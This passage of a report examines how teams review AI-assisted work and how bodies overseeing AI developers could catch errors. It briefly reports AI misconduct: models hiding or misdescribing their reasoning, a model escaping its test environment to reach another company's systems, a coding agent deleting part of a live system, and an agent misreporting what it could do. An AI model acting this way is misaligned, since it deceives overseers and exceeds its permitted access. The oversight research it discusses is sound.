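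In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) similarly found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more comments over AI-written code than over code by people. They studied 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, held between 2022 and November 2025. The finding fits the complaint about missing reasons, since reviewers may have to ask more questions to find out what the code is for. Some of the extra discussion was unproductive. In one conversation, an AI agent offered to move part of its work into a separate change, but when the reviewer asked where that change was, the agent replied that it couldn't create one.

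Comment counts don't show which bugs reviewers overlooked, so the code's polish could still affect what they miss. To test this, researchers would need to plant the same bug in tidy and untidy versions of the same code.

Developers also worry about problems that build up slowly. One wrote that "when no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it." People learn to review partly by writing code and by getting careful reviews of it, so a team that does less of both may become worse at reviewing. Agarwal and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which shallow reviews leave people less able to do thorough ones later.

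### Who counts as a second person?

Agarwal and colleagues' own data from public GitHub projects seem more hopeful. In mid-2025, more than half of the accepted changes written by AI agents had no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, the same as for changes written by people. At He and colleagues' company, the share without human review rose over a similar period. The two results are compatible because the company was handling a very large number of changes of all kinds, while the GitHub figure covers only changes by AI agents. Projects had often accepted those changes unread when the tools were new.

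But the person who reviews an agent's change is sometimes the developer who requested it. For 40% of the agent-written changes, that developer was the only person who examined the code. GitHub lists the agent as the author, so the developer can appear to be an independent reviewer. However, a developer who misunderstood the task when instructing the agent will probably misunderstand it again when checking the result. Agarwal and colleagues found that AI-written changes got more independent review than human-written ones if this developer was counted as a reviewer, and less if the developer was counted as the author.

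### What AI reviewers notice

AI reviewers comment on a narrower range of things than people do. In Zhong and colleagues' data, more than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments suggested an improvement to the code or pointed out a defect. People did both too, but 31% of their comments on colleagues' code were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something. Another 4% to 6% shared knowledge, for example by pointing to an existing file that showed how the project handled a similar problem.

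Such questions tend to start a conversation. About half of the reviews between people continued past the first comment, while 85% to 87% of reviews started by an AI ended there. An author can fix a bug an AI points out without explaining anything.

AI reviewers made 88,011 specific code suggestions, compared with 25,673 from human reviewers. Developers adopted 16.6% of the AI suggestions and 56.5% of the human ones, so the number adopted was about the same, roughly 14,600 from AI and 14,500 from people. But developers had to read and set aside about five AI suggestions for each one they adopted, compared with an average of less than one for human suggestions.

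Some of the unadopted suggestions had value. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 that had received replies. About 29% were wrong, but for 24% the developer fixed the problem another way, so the AI may have been right that a problem existed. A colleague's suggestions may also be adopted more often partly because the developer wants that colleague's approval.

The AI reviewers in these data date from 2025 or earlier. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, tested newer models on an unusual kind of file, the instructions that tell AI agents how to behave in a project. One careless line in such a file can affect everything an agent does there, but 72% of the 2,870 changes they studied got no substantive review. When reviewers based on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 examined changes that people had reviewed carefully, they raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of the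 concerns those people had raised. They mostly missed concerns about whether an instruction was true, necessary or out of date.

This shows that an AI review and a human review of the same file can have very little in common, so a team that replaces one with the other may lose checks it didn't know it had. It doesn't mean that the models miss 96% of bugs in ordinary code. The files they reviewed were instructions in plain English, which have no tests that show whether they work, and the models got no credit for real problems that the human reviewers had missed.

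The reviewer and the author may also be the same system. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an AI reviewed AI-written code, and in 94% of them an agent was reviewing its own work. If an agent tends to miss the same kinds of errors it makes, its approval adds little evidence that the code is correct.

Meta has tried to help developers review the code they instruct an AI to write. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers what the developer wanted from their conversation with the AI, summarises what the finished code does, flags any differences between the two, and points out the parts that most need human review. The researchers, most of whom work at Meta, report that nobody has traced a defect to a self-reviewed change since the system launched.

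That result depends on people finding defects and tracing them correctly, and some defects may take months to appear. The approach returns part of the checking to the person who knows what the code was supposed to do. But if no colleague also reviews the code, nobody else learns how it works.

### Poor work passed to colleagues

Outside software, people often check a colleague's work without anyone calling it a review. A manager reads a report before acting on it, or an accountant notices that a total looks odd. These checks leave few records, so the evidence comes mainly from surveys.

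The best-known study is a September 2025 survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks polished but is of little use to its recipient. *Why People Create AI “Workslop”* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) reports that 41% of respondents could recall a specific case that had affected their work. Fifty-three percent admitted that at least some of the AI-generated work they sent to colleagues was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality.

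BetterUp, which sells coaching, produced the survey with a Stanford University laboratory. Niederhoffer is BetterUp's chief scientist and Robichaux its chief executive. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* presents the findings alongside an advertisement for the company's platform. It estimates that each incident takes up two hours, and that the cost is $186 a month per employee and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. But $186 a month for 10,000 people would come to $22 million a year. The figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the 40% or so who receive such work.

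The commercial interest doesn't make the answers false, and people have little reason to exaggerate how much poor work they send. A bigger limitation is that the published results have no comparable figure for work done without AI. Colleagues sent each other careless reports before AI too, so the results can't show how much careless work it has added. People may also blame AI for a bad document that a colleague wrote unaided.

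Niederhoffer and colleagues mostly blame management. The main reason respondents gave for sending such work was that they had too much to do, and 41% said their leaders had encouraged them to use AI without detailed instructions. Employees who trusted their team produced 61% less of it. This may be because they could admit to being unsure and ask for help, as research on psychological safety would suggest, but teams with more trust may also have lighter workloads.

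### Who does the checking?

People who write a report themselves notice some of their mistakes as they write. When an AI drafts the report, someone has to decide to check it, and if the person who requested it doesn't, the checking is left to the people who receive it.

When AI helps write a report, the author may save less time than colleagues lose checking it. Suppose a report used to take four hours to write and now takes half an hour, but each of its five readers needs an extra hour to find out which figures are right. The author saves three and a half hours, but the readers spend five more between them. The author notices the saving, but the extra work is spread over five people who may never discuss it with each other.

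Leaving the checking to recipients also goes against Cherns's advice to control errors near their source. The author knows what the client asked for, while a reader may have only the report.

Recipients often don't know that they have more checking to do. A carefully written document used to suggest that somebody had thought about it, and with AI it no longer does. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026), a study of Microsoft staff, cites earlier research which found that people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less and seemed less competent. People therefore have a reason not to mention that they used AI, even though knowing this would prompt readers to check more closely.

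People who send work for review can also doubt whether their colleague has read it. In one of the interviews that Van Nuenen and colleagues examined, a worker said they wrote requests to a colleague as if prompting an AI, because they assumed she would paste them into one. If she did the same with a report someone sent her to check, her comments would not show that a person had read it.

Authors could instead say what they have checked, whether or not they used AI. A note such as "I compared the costs with the invoices but haven't checked the sales forecast" takes a few seconds to write and helps readers decide where to focus. Authors who realize while writing the note that they haven't checked the costs can still do so before sending the report.

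## How do errors come to light once AI is part of the work?

In April 2025 two American law firms submitted a brief citing nonexistent court decisions. A lawyer at one firm had used AI for the research, and nobody at either firm had checked it. Enough is public about this case and two others, involving the consultancy Deloitte and the retailer Amazon, to examine who made each error, who could have caught it, who did, and how late.

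### From one law firm to another

Lawyers from two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented the plaintiff in *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute. According to the 2025 sanctions order from the federal court for the Central District of California, an Ellis George lawyer used several AI tools to produce an outline and sent it to K&L Gates, where colleagues worked it into a ten-page brief. The K&L Gates lawyers didn't know that AI had produced the research, and they didn't ask.

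Either firm could have caught the errors by looking up the citations. About 9 of the 27 were wrong in some way, so looking up three at random would have had a 72% chance of including at least one of the nine. But some of the nine were real cases with smaller mistakes. If only two of the decisions were invented, checking only whether three random cases existed would have had a 21% chance of finding an invented one.

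Michael Wilner, the retired judge for whom the brief was written, caught the problem within hours of its arrival around noon on 14 April. The court had appointed him special master to settle a dispute over which documents the insurer could keep private. The authorities cited in the brief interested him enough that he looked them up, and he found that one long quotation did not appear in the decision cited for it. The AI's errors would have been hard to notice by reading alone, because they were close to what the law actually said. The insurer's lawyers had no chance to find them first, because both sides submitted their briefs at the same time.

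Wilner emailed the lawyers that day about two citations he couldn't confirm. K&L Gates removed those two and sent the brief back with about half a dozen other AI errors still in it. The lawyers submitted sworn statements and the original outline, which showed what had happened, only after Wilner demanded an explanation. He rejected the plaintiff's requests for documents and ordered the firms to pay $31,100. In the order, he concedes that the invented material almost ended up in a judicial decision.

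### Seven rounds of checking

Deloitte's errors took longer to surface, although more people had looked for them. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the firm to review the system that enforces the obligations of people on unemployment benefits. The department agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse computer code. Just before delivering the report, dated 4 July 2025, Deloitte's team also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and complete and format the citations. Deloitte explained this two months later in a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025).

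| When | Who checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Before delivery | Deloitte's team | Some of the AI's errors, but not all |
| 1 July 2025 | Department staff | Broken links in footnotes |
| 22 August | An academic and a journalist | Invented books and articles |
| 27 August | The journalist | An invented quotation from a judge |
| Later | Department staff | More sources they couldn't find |
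| By 26 September | Deloitte, under its chief risk officer | Errors to fix in a corrected version |
| By 3 February 2026 | Not stated | Further corrections |

The department's staff came close to catching the errors in July. Emails that DEWR (2025) released show that they tested links in a draft and listed the broken ones as formatting problems. It isn't clear whether the draft already contained the invented sources, but the ones the journalist later asked about had no links, so testing links would not have exposed them.

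Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, spotted a suspect source without needing any links. The report credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, with a book that Rudge had never heard of and whose title lay outside her field. He told Fortune (2025) that he knew "instantaneously" that the book was either made up by AI or a very well-kept secret. In a team, knowing who works on what would be part of the team's transactive memory, but here the person who knew was outside both organisations. Correspondence that DEWR (2025) released confirms that the department learned of the invented sources seven weeks after the date of the report, from a journalist who had heard from a welfare academic.

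Department staff then went through the references one by one. They listed as accurate two citations that place the same 2018 article in different journals, so they probably missed an error even in a check devoted to references.

The list also shows that Deloitte replaced a non-existent article about lessons from the social security system with a real one by the same author about the structure of the information commissioner's office. According to Futurism, Rudge complained that the corrected report had replaced single fake references with several new ones. A source added afterwards may support a claim, but the claim can't have come from it. Correcting a citation can therefore hide the more serious problem that the original claim had no source.

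Deloitte's account of its checking changed. On 2 September it wrote that staff had reviewed the AI's output in line with its policies and had missed some errors. Throughout September it maintained that the errors did not affect its findings. In an apology on 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) notes that another version replaced the corrected one in February 2026.

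### Two accounts of Amazon's outages

The failures of Amazon's shop in early March 2026 were obvious, but their cause is disputed. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, the shop had four serious incidents in a week, including one in which customers could not check out or see prices for six hours.

The first account comes from internal documents that the Financial Times obtained. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that a briefing note for a meeting on 10 March described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among several factors. Roytburg adds that the note dated the start of the pattern to the third quarter of the previous year, and that the reference to AI disappeared before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly wrote in an email that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more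 senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes.

Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributed the outage to its own systems, which had let one team's mistake spread too far. It also denied introducing any new approval requirement and said the Financial Times had corrected some of its first claims.

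The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. If an engineer types in a change that an AI recommended, the change is AI-assisted but contains no AI-written code. The note also covered several months, while Amazon's statement covers about a week. The accounts of the sign-off rule are harder to reconcile, but they could both be right if managers proposed the rule and then dropped it.

By Amazon's account, someone who knew the wiki page was out of date could have caught the error if the engineer had asked them. The tool could also have shown the engineer the page and its date. In its statement, Amazon didn't say which of the incidents this was or how long it took to find the cause.

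Amazon and the Financial Times had earlier disagreed about why one of the company's cloud services failed in December 2025. The newspaper blamed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, which had deleted and recreated part of the system it was working on, as Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* recounts. Amazon called it user error, because someone had set the access permissions wrongly, and said the same could have happened with any tool. Both descriptions can be true, so whether the outage is recorded as an AI failure depends on which cause the investigator chooses.

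### What a reviewer doesn't know to look for

The lawyers at K&L Gates received AI-generated research without knowing it, and people often don't disclose that they used AI. In their 47-country survey, Lockey and Gillespie found that 61% of employees had avoided revealing when they used AI, and 55% had passed off AI-generated material as their own. Two thirds of those who used AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it. These are shares of people, so they don't show how many documents contain undisclosed AI text. The 61% may also include trivial cases, such as not mentioning that AI had tidied up an email, but passing off AI-generated material as one's own is harder to dismiss as trivial.

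People have a reason to hide their use of AI, since admitting it can make others trust them less and see them as less competent. Van Nuenen and colleagues cite 2025 studies of these effects by Schilke and Reimann and by Reif and colleagues. Van Nuenen and colleagues also point out that inexperienced staff gain the most from AI and have the most reason to hide it, because others already doubt what they can do without help. These staff probably also produce the work that most needs careful review.

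Some loss of trust is reasonable if AI-written work contains more invented sources. The problem is that an author who admits using AI loses trust, while a colleague who used it and said nothing does not.

AI can also hide a worker's doubts from reviewers, who could otherwise use hesitant wording in a draft to decide where to look first. Van Nuenen and colleagues searched their 1,250 interviews for cases where AI might hide a worker's uncertainty or gaps in knowledge. Workers let this happen in 93% of the cases the researchers found and tried to avoid it in only 2%.

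People were more careful when they might have to account for where a claim came from. Scientists were nine times as likely to describe guarding against this problem as allowing it. One scientist checked every reference because the AI invented quotations about half the time and the application would go to people "who know the subject". Expecting an expert reader may therefore lead authors to check their work, even if that reader never finds an error.

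Knowing that AI was involved also changes how far an error casts doubt on the rest of the work. The two bad citations Wilner found could have been a tired lawyer's slips, which would have given little reason to doubt the other 25. But if they came from an AI tool that had supplied the research, the others were suspect too. K&L Gates treated the two as isolated mistakes, and Wilner had to ask again to learn that they weren't.

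A partial disclosure can also mislead. DEWR knew that Deloitte was using AI on computer code, so it had no particular reason to suspect the footnotes. Deloitte later told the Department of Finance that it had informed DEWR of the cause of the errors. DEWR replied that nobody had told it the cause was AI, and demanded the return of the final instalment of A$97,587. In its letter, DEWR also noted that Deloitte had admitted its staff had not followed the firm's policy on telling clients about AI. Even then, in its list of changes to the corrected report, Deloitte mentioned only that the methodology now recorded the agreed use of AI, not that AI had completed the citations.

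Incident investigators need still more detail, such as what the person asked, which model answered, what sources it used and what the person changed afterwards. Amazon could trace one mistake to an old wiki page because it knew that an AI tool had drawn on that page. If the engineer hadn't mentioned the tool, investigators might have blamed the engineer's carelessness and left the page to mislead the next person who asked.

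### The errors that never make the news

Outsiders made the decisive catch in both professional cases. Rudge had no connection with the review, and Wilner belonged to neither firm, although the brief was meant for him. In a second Deloitte report, on health care in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, the local news outlet The Independent also found errors that AI may have produced (Fortune, November 2025).

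But these cases can't show that outsiders usually find the errors, because an error that a colleague catches before the work goes out rarely becomes public. Deloitte's team caught some of the AI's mistakes before delivering the report, but that became public only because the team missed others and the firm had to explain itself.

Suppose AI introduces 1,000 errors into a company's work. Staff catch 900 before the work leaves the company, outsiders find 40, and nobody ever finds the other 60. If the press reports only the errors outsiders find, readers will conclude that outsiders catch them all, even though staff caught 90%. Readers also won't know about the 60 errors that nobody found.

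The kind of error also affects whether it becomes public. Anyone with a library catalogue can show that a book doesn't exist, and the embarrassment makes a good story. A wrong assumption in an internal budget may do more damage, but few outsiders will see it. Invented citations are therefore probably heavily overrepresented among published failures.

Incident databases share this bias because they rely heavily on the press. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm, documents *Lacey* with published reports such as WebProNews' *Judge Sanctions Law Firms $31,000 for Error-Filled AI-Generated Brief* (2025). The AI-written summary in OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an entry in another public monitor, states the disputed account of the outages as fact and extends it to Amazon's cloud services, which the company says were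 unaffected. News reports can also state disputed claims as fact. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presents the sign-off rule as already in force and omits Amazon's denial.

Neither database is enough to calculate an error rate, which also requires the total number of documents or code changes that people produced with AI, including those where nothing went wrong. Companies are better placed to count their own errors and output. Amazon told The Stack that it reviews incidents internally whether or not they affect customers, so it has records of failures that the public never sees. Other companies may have few such records. Futurism cites a Financial Times report that the six largest accounting firms in the United Kingdom had not formally monitored how AI affects the quality of their audits.

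To estimate how often errors are caught, a company could check a random sample of its AI-assisted work and record who, if anyone, had already found each error (the author, a colleague or a client). Counting only the errors people choose to report could mislead, because a rise may only mean that staff have become more open, as Edmondson's hospital study suggested.

Two reviewers working separately could also estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, so perhaps the second found half of all errors, which would make the total 30. Together they found 25, leaving about 5. The real number missed is probably higher, because the two reviewers are likely to miss the same kinds of errors.

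## What does this mean for the institutions that oversee AI?

Boards, regulators, auditors and safety teams are supposed to notice when an AI system is dangerous or its developer has made a mistake. They are teams too, so they can overlook a fact that only one member knows, or assume that a colleague has already checked. Some also use the kind of system they oversee. In 2025 Anthropic's safety staff used Claude to visualise their data, and its security staff used it to analyse unfamiliar code.

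AI also does much of the work that these people have to judge. Bodkin and colleagues write that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. A person can supervise and approve work without understanding it. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

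### How an error could pass a release committee

Suppose an AI developer will release a new model only if it breaks into no more than 10% of the computers in a hacking test. The model makes 200 attempts, each limited to an hour. It succeeds in 16, fails in 124 and runs out of time in 60. The test script counts the unfinished attempts as failures, so the success rate is 8%. But if five of those 60 attempts would have succeeded with more time, the rate would be 10.5%, which is over the limit.

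The company's AI assistant reviews the script and approves it, because the script does what its author intended and counting an unfinished attempt as a failure looks reasonable. A human reviewer might have asked what happens when an attempt runs out of time, since people ask such questions far more often than AI reviewers do.

The assistant then condenses 300 pages of test results into a three-page summary for the release committee. The summary includes the 8% figure and the limit, but the unfinished attempts appear only in the full results, which none of the five members has time to read.

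One member watched some of the tests and remembers that several attempts were close to succeeding when the hour ran out. At the meeting, she asks whether an hour was long enough. Nobody else saw those attempts, the chair points out that 8% is below the limit, and the committee votes for release. In the minutes, the assistant records only that members discussed the test and confirmed the result.

Six months later, an auditor wants to know whether anyone had doubts. Asking the same assistant to search the records doesn't help, because the question isn't in them. The code review, the summary and the minutes all rely on the same count, and only the code review was a check on it, even though the three look like separate confirmations.

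People could have made each of these mistakes too. But the reviewer, the analyst and the secretary would have been three different people, and any of them might have wondered about the unfinished attempts and mentioned them to somebody. If one model does all three jobs, it may miss the same thing each time.

The example also assumes an honest mistake. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on the news site Axios, Mills (2026) reports that researchers say the companies' most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or described it deceptively. If such a model summarised the evidence about itself, the committee couldn't assume that omissions were accidental, and the model's accuracy on ordinary reports would offer little reassurance.

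### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, including some used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

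The provider also has to enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness alone may achieve little, since a warning about GPT-4's mistakes didn't lead participants in Boston Consulting Group's study to challenge its output.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them for most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI that is part of a regulated product.

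Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate, even though a false match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a refused entry.

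The two-person check is the closest Article 14 comes to governing a team, but it doesn't guarantee independence. The Act's explanatory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Article 14 also has no rule on whether the second person may know the first one's verdict. If the operator tells a colleague "that's him" before the colleague looks, the second opinion is a weaker check.

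Otherwise, the article covers what a system must allow its individual overseers to do. It sets no limit on how many cases an overseer may handle in an hour, and no procedure for when two overseers disagree. A provider could hardly control the workload, because the organisation that uses the system sets it. But an overseer with the authority to stop a system may rarely do so if a manager complains about every delay.

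Regulators could still take working conditions into account by testing whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that there is a stop button and that staff have had training. In an experiment, a regulator could give overseers their normal workload, include some outputs known to be wrong, and count how many they stop. Overseers who were tired or afraid of their manager would do worse, so the result would reflect working conditions that the law does not mention.

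The release committee would probably fall outside Article 14, because deciding whether to release a model is not one of the high-risk uses. Rules that apply only after a model's release would also not cover some of the danger. Bodkin and colleagues point out that AI developers use their models internally before release, and that recent serious incidents involved unreleased models.

### Can anyone explain the work?

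In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed a comprehension audit, in which auditors would test whether people at AI companies still understand what they are building. The test resembles the oral examination of a doctoral thesis. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme that makes evidence of this understanding a condition for continuing development.

Auditors would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, and study it without telling the people responsible. They would then call those people at short notice to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. In the meeting, those people could use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or produce answers.

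The audit assesses the group as a whole, so at least one member has to be able to answer questions about each important aspect. The group needs to thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and why its members made their decisions, and to know the results well. Nobody has to explain why the model behaves as it does, because the industry doesn't fully understand that.

An auditor of the hacking test might ask what the script does when an attempt runs out of time. If an AI wrote the script and nobody on the team can answer, the team could fail the audit. The company would then have to pause every release that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until the team could show that it understood the work. After repeated failures, the company would have to suspend the unit's right to release anything and withdraw affected releases.

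Auditors couldn't examine everything. If a share f of the work would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding one. At 5%, the same chance takes 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of about 22 audits, which would have a 90% chance of finding a failure if the rate were 10%, but only a 68% chance if it were 5%. Auditors could improve these odds by choosing work that looks suspicious, for example because nobody commented on it.

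The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time, or 45 hours per audit, and about 150 hours of the company's. That is not much time for a company whose mistakes could do serious harm, but nobody has tried the pilot yet.

Bodkin and colleagues discuss several objections. They favour mandatory audits by auditors whom the company doesn't choose, because auditors who depend on a company for income or access may be reluctant to fail it. The notice would be short because people could otherwise study for the meeting. A company might also blame its engineers for not understanding work that it had pressed them to hand over to AI. To prevent this, the proposal makes the whole group responsible and bars the company from punishing individuals. That may be hard to enforce, since colleagues will know whose audit delayed the release.

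A more basic limitation is that people can understand their work perfectly and still be wrong. Under the proposed grading rules, an error of scientific judgement isn't a failure, although the auditors should point it out. An engineer who could explain why the script counts unfinished attempts as failures would pass, and the 8% figure could go uncorrected.

The auditors may also use AI to prepare, as long as they understand the work well enough to run the meeting themselves. If they use the developer's assistant, it might omit the same information from their briefing that it left out of the committee's summary.

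Some indirect evidence suggests the audits could help even when they find nothing. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Staff who know they may have to explain a piece of work might read it more carefully before approving it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand.

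### Doubts inside AI companies

An audit can reveal what people don't understand, but it is less likely to reveal a danger that they understand well and are afraid to mention.

In November 2026, more than two dozen sources told Mills about internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

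OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may slow down or hold back even when this is costly. It added that, to improve security, it had delayed training a recent model.

Two dozen sources can't show what share of employees have these doubts, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. The companies could find out by privately asking everyone who worked on a model whether they would release it. If 30% said no and the release committee had voted unanimously to release the model, the board would have a reason to ask why nobody on the committee had objected.

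Employees who raise concerns outside the company may risk their jobs or their money. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise it, although this put nearly $2 million in shares at risk. The company backed down after press coverage. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way her colleagues may become more cautious about raising concerns.

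Many whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal conduct, but AI can be dangerous without anyone breaking the law. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, goes somewhat further. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the act protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, including a misleading statement about catastrophic risks by a large developer. Employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents are also protected when they report a danger that breaks no law, but only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

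The committee member who asked about the hour limit would probably get little help from this before the release. Even if her job were covered, she would need reasonable cause to believe the danger was catastrophic, and she only has a doubt about a test. If the company later published the 8% figure as evidence that the model was safe, she might be able to report that as a misleading statement.

SB 53 also requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel for such concerns, and to update the employee every month and the board every quarter. An employee can use the channel in good faith, but protection against retaliation requires reasonable cause. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported worry may therefore have no claim if the company works out who sent it and retaliates, and working that out may not be hard if only four people knew about the problem.

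The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against an employee. The law defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine would be less than 0.002% of that revenue. The employee can also sue for damages, which may be a stronger deterrent.

Critics quoted in the San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* object that the law, SB 53, leaves out contractors and most staff. The article compares it with aviation, car and railway laws that protect anyone who reports a hazard. SB 53 does cover warnings about a foreseeable catastrophe, so the article overstates the gap when it says in a table that the law offers no protection before harm occurs. One of the bill's sponsors, Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, defends the narrower scope, arguing that if too many people were protected,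 more of them would use the law unfairly and reveal trade secrets.

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has protected people who report violations of the AI Act from retaliation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, this protection includes contractors and suppliers, although some countries may implement it late. Employees can report to the EU's AI Office through an online tool. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says the office gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, which is too slow to affect a release planned for next week.

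As of August 2026, federal protection for employees of US AI companies was still a proposal. The bill that Sayidali and colleagues favour would protect warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, and would not require a minimum number of deaths. They mention an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They say it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand.

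Better laws would help with the most serious cases, but most mistakes come to light through smaller remarks. The committee member, for example, needed an answer to her question rather than legal help.

### Six measures for overseers

Overseers could change how they work without waiting for new laws. Six measures follow from the research on teams and AI, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

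| Measure | Status | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Record a judgement before seeing AI advice | Inferred | Cadets and quiz teams did well this way, but neither study tried the reverse order |
| Review by a different model, or by none | Inferred | Leading models from different companies share many errors |
| Plant errors | Tested on individuals, to measure how well they check | People caught most simple errors but fewer than a third of the hardest |
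| Protect reviewing time | Tested on individuals | Under a ten-second limit, pathologists misled by AI ended up further from the truth |
| Record minority views | Inferred | Human groups that really disagreed made better decisions |
| Disclose AI use without penalty | Inferred | People who admit using AI lose trust |

None of the six is labelled "tested in teams", because the experiments either made no comparison with an alternative, studied people working alone or didn't use AI. Nobody seems to have tested any of the six in a team that oversees AI.

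Before reading the summary, each member of the release committee could spend about ten minutes writing down what would make them vote against release. The member who had watched the tests might have written that an hour was too short, and the committee could then have checked whether the summary mentioned that concern. Members should probably keep their verdicts to themselves until everyone has shared what they know, because groups in hidden-profile experiments did better that way.

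A different model might also fail to flag that unfinished attempts were counted as failures, so changing the supplier isn't enough. Having a person read a few of the original records may help more. If 60 of 200 attempts were unfinished, ten records chosen at random would have a 97% chance of including at least one. A sample this small is less likely to catch rare problems. If only two of the 200 attempts had gone wrong, it would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of them.

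A committee could measure how many errors it misses by having an outsider plant known flaws in the evidence, keep a list of them and remove them before the vote. If members caught 12 out of 20, the best estimate would be that they catch 60% of such errors, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. This estimate would apply to real errors only if they were as hard to notice as the planted ones. Chan and colleagues make a similar proposal, in which companies check whether their oversight would catch an AI told to sabotage their research. Bodkin and colleagues note that this mainly tests automated oversight rather than the people involved.

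Protected reviewing time is harder to provide than to promise. At two minutes a page, the 300 pages of test results would take each member ten hours. If the five members divided the pages, each would need only two hours but would know things the others didn't. The committee would then have to make sure everyone reported what they had found, or it would create its own hidden profile.

Minutes should record minority views in the dissenter's own words, with a written reply from the decision-maker. The question about the hour limit would then have reached the auditor. But a record can discourage dissent, as the US Federal Reserve's transcripts may have done. Showing these notes only to the board and the auditor might reduce that risk, though an employee who fears the board would still hold back.

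The author's note on what a person has checked could also disclose which model did the rest. With such notes, the auditor would have seen at once that the same model had been used for the code review, the summary and the minutes. Requiring a note from everyone, including those who used no AI, would make it routine.

### Would people do better without AI?

Some of these measures require people to do by hand what an assistant does in seconds, and people may do it worse. The law students and the pathologists were more accurate on average with AI, and the software company that doubled its output didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes.

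Delay can also be dangerous. If people take two weeks to approve a security fix that an assistant could have reviewed in an hour, attackers have almost two more weeks to exploit the flaw.

These are good reasons to let AI review the work, but not to let it do all the reviewing. Even if the assistant is the better reviewer, a person may find some of the errors it missed by examining the work separately instead of only reading its approval. The company could let AI review everything and have people examine a random sample, along with any decision that is hard to reverse, such as releasing a model for download, since the company can't recall the copies.

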